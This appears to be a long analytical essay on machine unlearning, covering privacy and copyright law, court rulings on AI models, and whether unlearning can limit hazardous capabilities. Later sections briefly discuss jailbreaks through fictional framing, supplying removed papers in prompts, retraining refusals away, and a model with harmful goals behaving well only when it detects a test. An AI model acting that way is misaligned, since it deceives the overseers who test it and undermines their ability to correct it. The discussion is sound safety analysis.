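The clearest precedent for output suppression comes from search engines. In 2019, the EU Court of Justice ruled that when Google has to remove a link from the results for a person's name, EU law requires it to do so on the versions of its search engine for all member states, but not on every version worldwide. Where necessary, Google also had to take measures to prevent, or at least "seriously discourage", users in those states from reaching the link through a search for the name. Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage.

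A court has therefore accepted suppression that is imperfect and limited to one territory. But a search engine points to pages that others published, and those pages may be lawful. A chatbot's developer chose the training data, and its model writes the answers. If the developer had no right to use the data, hiding the answers from Europeans would not make that use lawful.

Some complaints about chatbots do not concern any training document. In March 2025, the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who, ChatGPT had falsely said, murdered two of his children. The answer also included true details about his family and home town. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model to stop it producing inaccurate results. If no training document contained the accusation, there was nothing to put in a forget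 set. Deleting the true documents about the man would not have addressed his complaint, and might have left the model with even less accurate information about him.

A model can also infer true facts about a person after a developer has removed all of her data. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user gives the model the person's address and other public details. The model combines these with what it learned from similar people and reveals something about her health. They think suppression may suit this problem better than removal, since the inference may rest entirely on data from people who consented. California's privacy regulators already treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

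### Why copyright protects wording and not facts

Copyright can protect an author's wording, but not the facts it reports. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher could copy names, towns and phone numbers from another company's directory because facts are not original to whoever writes them down. If copyright covered facts, a writer's first biographer could stop others from stating where the writer was born. A person's phone number is therefore outside copyright, although the GDPR protects it as personal data.

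The line is less clear for fiction, since a novelist also invents the characters and events. Still, a publisher has a much stronger claim if a model recites a chapter than if it can state how the book ends. The Harry Potter method fell short as data removal in Lee and colleagues' test, but it came close to what a publisher worried about recitation would want.

Developers also copy works when they assemble a dataset. In the United States, fair use may protect this copying. Bogen and colleagues report that courts in the most similar earlier cases accepted intermediate copies made to produce something new, but they expect courts to be less willing to accept a generated output that is substantially similar to the original, unless the output parodies or comments on the original. Unlearning methods cannot separate lawful uses of a work from infringing ones, so a developer who removes a picture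 of Spider-Man may prevent lawful parodies along with infringing copies.

### Whether a model contains copies

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions a week apart in November 2025.

On 4 November, the High Court in London ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a picture library, against Stability AI, which develops the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures for training, but its witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, this left Getty little option but to drop its claim about training. Getty also dropped its claim about infringing outputs because, it said, Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question. This output suppression removed the need for an injunction on that claim, although the same article expresses doubt that blocking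 a few prompts was much of a victory.

The remaining copyright claim was about the model itself. BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* explains that Getty argued the parameters were a transformed version of its photographs, so anyone who imported or distributed the model in the United Kingdom was dealing in infringing copies. The judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports her conclusion that the model had never done any of these.

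On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The parties agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. When a user simply asked for the lyrics of a named song, ChatGPT could produce large parts of them almost exactly. The court found the matches too long and complex to be coincidence.

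According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the Munich Regional Court held that fixing a text in mathematical form, for example as probability values, can count as copying it. GEMA did not have to show where the lyrics were in the parameters, only that the model could generate sequences that recognisably reproduced them. OpenAI had relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied the exception to assembling a dataset but not to training itself.

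The court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed a personality rights claim over altered lyrics wrongly attributed to the original lyricists. The injunction requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

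An output filter would not satisfy an injunction against storage, because the lyrics stay recoverable from the parameters. But the injunction also differs from a requirement to remove training data. If OpenAI retrained the model without its copies of the nine songs, but the dataset still included thousands of forum posts in which fans quoted the choruses, the new model might still recite them. On the court's reasoning, it would then still contain copies. A model that could no longer reproduce the lyrics would presumably comply, even if training on them had improved its German.

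The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court had evidence of nearly word-for-word output, whereas Stability argued that nobody could reconstruct the original pictures from its model's parameters. Research on memorisation suggests that both situations occur. A large model cannot store all of its training data, but it can store a famous chorus. A model may therefore contain copies of some works but not others, and the Munich test, which depends on what people can retrieve, allows for this better than a general statement about how models work.

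Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to incidental memorisation, and so undermined the purpose of the text and data mining exception. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a first assessment on the law blog TechnoLlama, finds parts of the court's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

Neither judgment is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. It says its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April. In England, the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't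 address all UK AI copyright questions* places the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The court held Suno liable for damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*) and prohibited it from producing close imitations of six songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*). It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3, which loses some detail but is still a copy (The Freelance, 2026, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*). The comparison works for songs that people can extract from the model, but not for most of the training data, which the model cannot reliably reproduce the way an MP3 file reproduces a recording. The second ruling also adds little independent support for the first, because the Suno case was before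 the same chamber of the court, as the European Audiovisual Observatory had pointed out.

### Which work caused the output

In the United States, an artist who sues for infringement has to prove copying, and a defendant who created a similar work independently is not liable. Bogen and colleagues call one argument a developer might base on this rule "tempting but incorrect". The developer would retrain the model without the artist's picture and, if the new model still produced something substantially similar, argue that the picture had not caused the original output.

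Because training is random, comparing one model trained with the picture to one trained without it can be misleading. Suppose that 90% of models trained with the picture would draw a certain character, compared with 30% of models trained without it. In 27% of such pairs (0.9 × 0.3), both models will draw the character, and the picture will seem to have made no difference. If instead the picture had no effect and half of all models drew the character, then in a quarter of pairs only the model trained with the picture would draw it, and the artist could mistake this for proof of copying.

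Training many models of each kind would reduce this uncertainty, though the cost would be prohibitive for a large model. Even then, copies of the artist's work and works derived from it would usually remain in the dataset. CommonCanvas, for example, could draw Mickey Mouse although its developers had used only openly licensed images. As with the ten articles that report the same fact, removing any one of ten near-copies may make no difference. A developer could therefore test each copy in turn and find that it had no effect, although the model learned the character from them together.

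A better experiment would remove every copy and derivative of the artist's work, but someone would have to decide which works are derivatives, which is close to the question the court has to answer. Retraining without one file measures how much that file contributed given the rest of the dataset, whereas the artist can win by showing that her work reached the output by any route.

### Deleting the whole model

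Regulators can avoid these difficulties by ordering a company to destroy the model. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement or, often in copyright cases, model destruction. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures of customers who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical face descriptions it had created without express consent, and any facial-recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures.

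In a 2025 copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but it did not have to destroy or retrain a model. These terms matched the judge's earlier ruling that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

European regulators have similar options. The EDPB says they can order a company to erase the part of a dataset it used unlawfully. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. They may consider the harm to people, the amount of data, whether the measure is feasible, and whether the company could fix the problem by retraining the model.

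Destroying a model removes the influence of the unwanted data without anyone having to identify the documents. It also leaves no unlearned version for an attacker to compare with the old one, unless the company trains a replacement. But it also removes everything the model learned from other people's data, and Bogen and colleagues consider this an extreme response to one person's request. Destroying the company's model doesn't remove copies that other people have downloaded. The GDPR generally requires a company that erases personal data to tell those who received the data from it, and the EDPB thinks this duty may apply when one company has passed a model to another. A notice would do little about anonymous downloads. An order that covers only the model also allows the company to train another one on the same data.

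*Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, proposes that regulators match the remedy to the harm, ordering unlearning in less serious cases and destruction of the model in the worst. This is sensible as long as unlearning achieves what the less serious cases require.

### Approximate removal as reasonable effort

Privacy laws already make allowances that support accepting approximate removal. Some excuse organisations from deletion that would take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB lets regulators weigh technical and financial feasibility. Under the Google ruling, seriously discouraging users from finding the information can be enough. Time limits also favour quick methods. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90, and a company could not retrain a large model for each of thousands of requests. Collecting requests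 and retraining once for all of them would cost less, but people would have to wait.

Bogen and colleagues expect courts and regulators to judge suppression by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards, for example by having testers attack the model. Hutson and colleagues suggest that companies combine filters for everyday use with exact or certified methods for legally significant requests. The stronger methods would give companies a record to show auditors. They regard unlearning as a partial remedy that should accompany other measures, such as collecting less data.

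If a statute explicitly requires the removal of training data, Bogen and colleagues think methods that cannot guarantee removal would probably not suffice. The stronger methods that Hutson and colleagues recommend are the least available for large language models. Exact methods need preparation before training, and certified removal relies on assumptions that such models rarely meet or amounts of noise that they can rarely tolerate.

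Excusing companies because deletion is expensive could also reward those that failed to prepare for it. A company that kept no checkpoints or training logs would find deletion harder, and could then cite the difficulty as a reason to do less. Regulators could reduce this problem by considering what the company could reasonably have done before training as well as what it can do now. They would still have trouble checking its claims, because the final parameters do not prove that it followed any particular deletion procedure. Hutson and colleagues worry that incomplete technical fixes could replace real accountability.

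They also argue that unlearning may leave traces of a person even when the result is statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained without her data, and that these traces undermine her control over her information. This objection is too broad. If the two models really are indistinguishable, anything that can be learned about her from the unlearned model alone must come from other data, so a better method of removing her data would not help. The attacks they cite compare the unlearned model with an older version, so regulators have good reason to ask what happened to the old copies.

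Whether approximate removal is reasonable should depend on the person's complaint. If Susan is afraid that strangers will get her number from a chatbot, a method that withstands serious attempts at extraction gives her most of what she wants, even without a proof. If she objects to the training itself, retraining the model, destroying it or imposing a fine would address her complaint more directly.

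## Whether unlearning can control what models output and how people use it

A chatbot that gives a stranger someone's phone number causes harm just by answering. A hazardous answer can lead to an outbreak only if somebody acts on it, so a safety team also has to consider what people do with the model's output. Whether unlearning makes an outbreak less likely depends on how much changing the training data or parameters affects what people do.

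### What safety policy expects

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published an interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* for a government summit in Seoul. Bogen and colleagues quote its claim that "'Machine unlearning' can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as helping people make explosives, biological weapons or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. The claim is only that unlearning can help, so evidence that unlearning falls short on its own does not refute it. The word "remove" is doubtful, though, because most methods for language models only suppress outputs.

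Official documents from the same period define the danger by what people could do with a model's help. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The EU's AI Act also mentions lowered barriers to entry. OpenAI sets out its policy on dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. In the version that Bogen and colleagues quote, a model counted as high risk if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningfully better help that enabled people with only basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a CBRN threat.

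All of these definitions depend on the difference a model makes to a particular person, which safety researchers often call uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other sources alone)

A model that can recite a virology textbook gives little help to someone who already owns and understands the textbook. Tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP don't measure how likely a model is to output that knowledge or how likely people are to use it to cause harm. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that a user might have found the same information with a search engine, but they leave open whether existing models substantially lower the barrier.

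### From training data to harmful use

Three steps connect the training data to what a person does with a model:

parameters = A(training data)

output = F(parameters, prompt, filters)

use = G(output, the user's knowledge, materials and intentions)

A is the training procedure, as before, and F and G stand for everything that happens in the later steps. Data removal changes only what goes into the first step. The prompt enters at the second, and the user's knowledge and intentions enter at the third. Bogen and colleagues describe several mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do, and most of these arise because controlling one step does not control the next. One of their examples of unwanted training data, a scientific paper on designing novel viruses, can illustrate all of these mismatches.

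Suppressing outputs does not replace removal. A developer could add a filter that blocks any reply resembling a paper in the training data, but the paper would still have shaped the model's parameters, and an unusual prompt might get its content past the filter. The model could also still apply a skill it learned from the paper to other problems.

Retraining a model without the paper also does not guarantee that it will stop describing the technique. It may have learned enough from other papers, and deleting those too could remove legitimate knowledge of virology.

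A model's outputs also depend on the prompt. Someone who has the paper can paste its methods section into the prompt and ask the retrained model to explain it, as "UnUnlearning" describes. Bogen and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice test such as WMDP does not allow for this kind of open-ended reasoning. A model could therefore fail the test and still help a user who supplies the missing material.

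Finally, the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it. Suppose a user already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain a step he doesn't understand. Or suppose he lacks one detail of a chemical reaction, and that detail is harmless on its own and appears in many textbooks. In both cases, the answer could be the same one a chemistry student would get. It is dangerous because of what else this user knows and intends, which no unlearning method has access to.

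The 2024 version of the paper describes only these four mismatches. A longer version, which Bogen and colleagues presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds a fifth mismatch, that unlearning can have unintended consequences. Removing one set of facts may change the answers to questions that seem unrelated, and developers cannot always predict which ones. This makes the other mismatches harder to deal with. For example, a developer who widens the forget set because the model can still describe the technique also increases the risk of damaging something else.

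These arguments show that unlearning alone cannot guarantee safe outputs or safe uses, but not how often it fails. Liu and colleagues' results with narrow and broad filters showed that the failure rate varies a great deal, and a developer would reasonably treat a rare failure differently from a common one.

### When removal or suppression is necessary or sufficient

The 2024 version also includes four questions that the longer 2025 version leaves out. They are whether removal is necessary for a given policy aim, whether removal is sufficient, whether suppression is necessary, and whether suppression is sufficient. Bogen and colleagues answer each with examples because the answers depend on the aim.

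Removal may be necessary if the law forbids a developer to use some material at all, such as sexual images of children or intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Training on such images is itself wrong, and hiding them from users does not correct that. Removal may be unnecessary for personal data that a company can lawfully process in some countries but not in others.

Removal may satisfy a deletion request, but it is not enough to prevent a certain kind of output. A model trained without any real intimate images could still produce a fake one of a particular woman by combining what it learned from other pictures with what a user supplies in the prompt.

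Suppression is necessary to prevent such fakes and pictures that look too much like Spider-Man. It may be irrelevant to somebody whose main complaint is that a company trained on her data without consent. Suppression will sometimes fail, so whether it is sufficient often depends on how much failure judges and policymakers decide is acceptable. It cannot be sufficient when the harm comes from an unsafe use of an innocuous answer.

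Bogen and colleagues conclude that people who call for unlearning usually want suppression, and that suppression is probably always necessary for limiting outputs. The second claim is too strong. If a developer deletes every trace of Susan's ten-digit phone number, a model can produce it only by guessing among ten billion possibilities, so a filter would add almost nothing. The claim does hold for information that a model can work out or approximate from other data, which includes most fictional characters and much of science. Hazardous biology probably contains both kinds of information.

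### Harmless facts and harmful combinations

A few pieces of information are dangerous enough in themselves that a developer could reasonably try to delete them everywhere. Bogen and colleagues suggest the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. But they also note that people can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing all of that chemistry to prevent this would go much too far.

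Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make this their main argument against relying on unlearning for safety. They argue that its limitations are more severe for controlling capabilities than for removing data. After a developer removes a particular method of making a chemical, the model may reconstruct it from harmless knowledge it retains. It might even suggest making a harmful substance from different materials by a route the developer had not considered. The second possibility is a hypothetical example, not something they observed.

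A thousand separate facts form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, too many for anyone to review for danger. Removing one fact would break every dangerous combination that contains it, but a fact that is useful in many dangerous combinations is probably useful in many more harmless ones. Having to check every combination is the worst case, though. Experts know which steps of a hazardous process are hardest and could concentrate on the facts those steps require.

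Barez and colleagues define forgetting as successful only if the model no longer shows or retains any knowledge or behaviour that the forget set demonstrates, and its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. A model that matched one retrained without the forget set could easily fail the first requirement. The second requirement protects only unrelated tasks, but the legitimate uses of dual-use knowledge are closely related to the harmful ones, so a method could satisfy the definition and still leave a hospital's security staff without useful help.

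Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning dual-use information could strongly affect beneficial uses, and the damage to ordinary computer security knowledge in one of Zhu and colleagues' tests supports this concern. The loss may also hurt legitimate users more than attackers, because a determined attacker can switch to another model or ignore a provider's terms, while a hospital generally cannot. A developer could preserve most of the benefit by keeping an unfiltered model for vetted defenders, but would have to pay for a second model and protect it from theft.

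Unlearning could also weaken other protections. Barez and colleagues say that it can interfere with a model's robustness, and that the losses in performance can accumulate when developers combine several safety techniques. Unlearning might, for example, make a model worse at refusing dangerous requests, because a model trained to refuse them has to recognise them. If developers have removed information about a toxin, the model may treat a question about it as ordinary chemistry and answer as well as it can.

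### Removing vulnerabilities, values and self-knowledge

Some researchers hope to use unlearning to change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. Barez and colleagues think it can help undo the effects of poisoned training data but are less hopeful about using it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks exploit functions the model needs. For example, a user might ask for dangerous instructions as part of a story, and a developer cannot remove the ability to write fiction without harming everyone else who uses it.

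They also doubt that removing selected knowledge can reliably change a model's values, meaning its tendency to act as people would prefer. They think this tendency emerges from the model's knowledge and abilities as a whole. O'Brien and colleagues' results with toxic text are consistent with this view, though they are limited to small models.

A more unusual proposal is to remove some of what a model knows about itself. Language models have shown some knowledge of who made them, how developers train them and how people use them. Researchers worry that a model with harmful goals could exploit this, for example by behaving well only when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues suggest that new unlearning methods could selectively remove this knowledge. Developers could then see how the model behaves when it does not know they are watching, and correct any misbehaviour before release.

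Removing a model's knowledge of AI systems and how they are tested might make tests more informative, but the model could infer some of that knowledge from context. A prompt with an unrealistic company, a set of tools and an obvious temptation may look like a test even to a model that has never read about testing. A deployed model also needs some of this knowledge, since it should be able to tell users that it is an AI system and when its training data ended.

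Barez and colleagues judge privacy the most viable of the uses they consider, because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data. They add that deletion is all or nothing under the law, while tests can give only probabilities. They overstate how rigid the law is, since European regulators can take cost and feasibility into account. Privacy still seems a more viable use than safety, since nobody can identify all the data that would help someone misuse biology.

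### Raising the cost of misuse

A safety measure can be worth having even if it isn't guaranteed to work. If removal makes a harmful project slower, more expensive or more likely to fail, some people will give up and others will make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people want a written procedure for something harmful. This table uses invented percentages for each person's chance of obtaining a usable one.

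| Group | People | Other sources only | With the original model | With the model after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 900 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Some training | 90 | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Experts | 10 | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Expected number who succeed | | 12.4 | 44 | 16.5 |

With the original model, 31.6 more people get a usable procedure than would with other sources alone. Removal prevents 27.5 of these extra successes, or 87%, even though it isn't certain to stop any one person. It makes little difference to the experts. Most of the reduction is among people with little or no training, who are also the main concern of the US executive order.

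On these assumptions, the lack of a guarantee is a poor reason to reject removal. The example also addresses part of the objection about uses. The developer does not have to identify which users mean harm, as long as removal reduces the help those users get by more than it reduces the help everyone else gets. This condition is hard to meet when the knowledge is dual-use.

The argument is weaker if a single success would be catastrophic. Reducing the expected number of successes from 44 to 16.5 is a large improvement for fraud, but with a weapon that could start a pandemic, either number would be a disaster. The real numbers for such a weapon would be far smaller, because the project needs more than a written procedure. Removal could then make a disaster considerably less likely, though still possible.

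The table also treats each person's attempt as separate. If anyone can download a model, one skilled person can train the removed knowledge back in and publish the result. Everyone else then only has to find and download a file, which takes almost no effort or money. Computing time would be little obstacle to the retraining, as O'Brien and colleagues' attack showed.

### Several layers of protection

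Bogen and colleagues recommend treating unlearning as one approach among many, including acceptable-use policies and licences that forbid certain uses. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also filter prompts and answers, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of those who break the rules. These measures address some of what unlearning misses. A prompt filter can detect a hazardous paper that a user has pasted in, even if the model was never trained on it, and a pattern of requests may reveal a user's intention even when no single answer would.

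For hosted models, this is a good reply to the objection that a model is not equivalent to its outputs, because the provider can also monitor prompts. It is a weaker reply to the objection about uses, because a provider sees only what happens on its own service, and someone who asks one innocuous question there may get the rest of the information elsewhere.

How much each layer adds depends on whether the same people can get past all of them. Suppose that a prompt filter stops 90% of attempts and that removal would also stop 90% on its own. If the two kinds of failure are independent, only 1% of attempts succeed:

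0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

But the 10% who get past the filter may be the most skilled users, who can also find the missing papers and put them in the prompt in disguised form. At the extreme, exactly the same people defeat both layers, and 10% still succeed. Testing the layers separately would not reveal this, so a safety team would have to let the same testers attack the whole system.

Layers can also conflict, because a filter has to keep information about the hazard even if the model does not. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which once tried to stop the spread of intimate images by asking people to upload the images to a tool that could then recognise them. Needing to keep such information is a serious drawback for private pictures, but it matters less for hazardous biology, because a provider can keep the filter and its data on its own computers.

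Adding more measures does not solve the problem of unintended consequences and may make it worse. If each of three measures independently blocks or spoils 3% of legitimate answers, together they affect about 9%. A developer using several measures could make each one less strict, but would then have to show that the measures fail in different circumstances.

### Models that anyone can download

A model's parameters do not include the provider's filters. Bogen and colleagues note that openly released models such as Meta's Llama cannot impose system-level safeguards by themselves, so developers who build on them have to add their own. A legitimate business may add them, but a person who wants a weapon will not. For open models, safeguards in the parameters are therefore the main technical means of restricting malicious users.

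This weakens the conclusion that suppression is usually what people want. A safety team may care only about outputs, but if the model is open, suppression controls those outputs only until somebody reverses it. Developers can't filter prompts once the user controls the whole system, and further training can undo changes that only make the model less likely to give certain answers. The difference between suppression and removal therefore matters in practice for safety as well as for privacy and copyright.

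The open-model argument therefore supports removal only if the removal lasts. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, which discusses a research paper, doubts that developers can achieve this efficiently after training. It describes a student model, which started from random parameters and was trained to copy another model's outputs. The student gave the same outputs as a model that relearned the unwanted ability more easily, but it relearned the ability slowly because it had never built the internal structure that the ability depends on. The post concludes that removal works only if the model never learns the ability or is damaged so much that the structure no longer exists. Even severe damage only makes it possible that the ability is gone.

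The author's suspicion that no method will succeed after training is a personal judgement, but it agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of filtering with circuit breaking. If it is right, developers have to decide what an open model should not know before they train it. If they discover a hazard after release, they can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the original.

An attacker can still give a model the papers that were filtered out of its training data, and if the model runs on the attacker's own computer, nobody else can inspect the prompts. The objections about prompts and uses are therefore strongest for open models, where lasting removal is also most valuable. Removal from an open model makes sense as a way to keep hard-to-find information from people who do not already have it.

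### Limiting ability and shaping behaviour

Many methods called unlearning are closer to alignment, the attempt to make a model behave as its developers intend. Bogen and colleagues make this point about output suppression in general. An aligned model may be able to explain how to make a toxin but refuse to do so. Capability control aims to make the model unable to explain it, regardless of who asks or whether the model would refuse.

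Training a model to refuse and removing its capabilities protect against different failures. Refusal training does not help if a user finds a successful jailbreak or trains the refusals away, whereas a model that lacks the information is of little use to that user even if it cooperates fully. But removing capabilities does not stop a model with harmful tendencies from acting on them with ordinary abilities, such as by deceiving someone, which requires no specialist knowledge of biology.

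On this view, some of Barez and colleagues' objections matter less. Knowledge removal cannot reliably correct a model's values, but that is not a problem if developers use other methods to do so. Their argument about harmless facts, however, applies directly to capability control, because combining facts is itself a capability, and most customers are paying for it.

Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope with what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Preventing people from ever using a personal computer to violate privacy or design a dangerous molecule would require giving up the flexibility that makes computers useful.

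The toaster comparison is convincing for broad abilities such as reasoning, reading and writing code, but less so for specialist facts, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost much more specialist knowledge than general usefulness.
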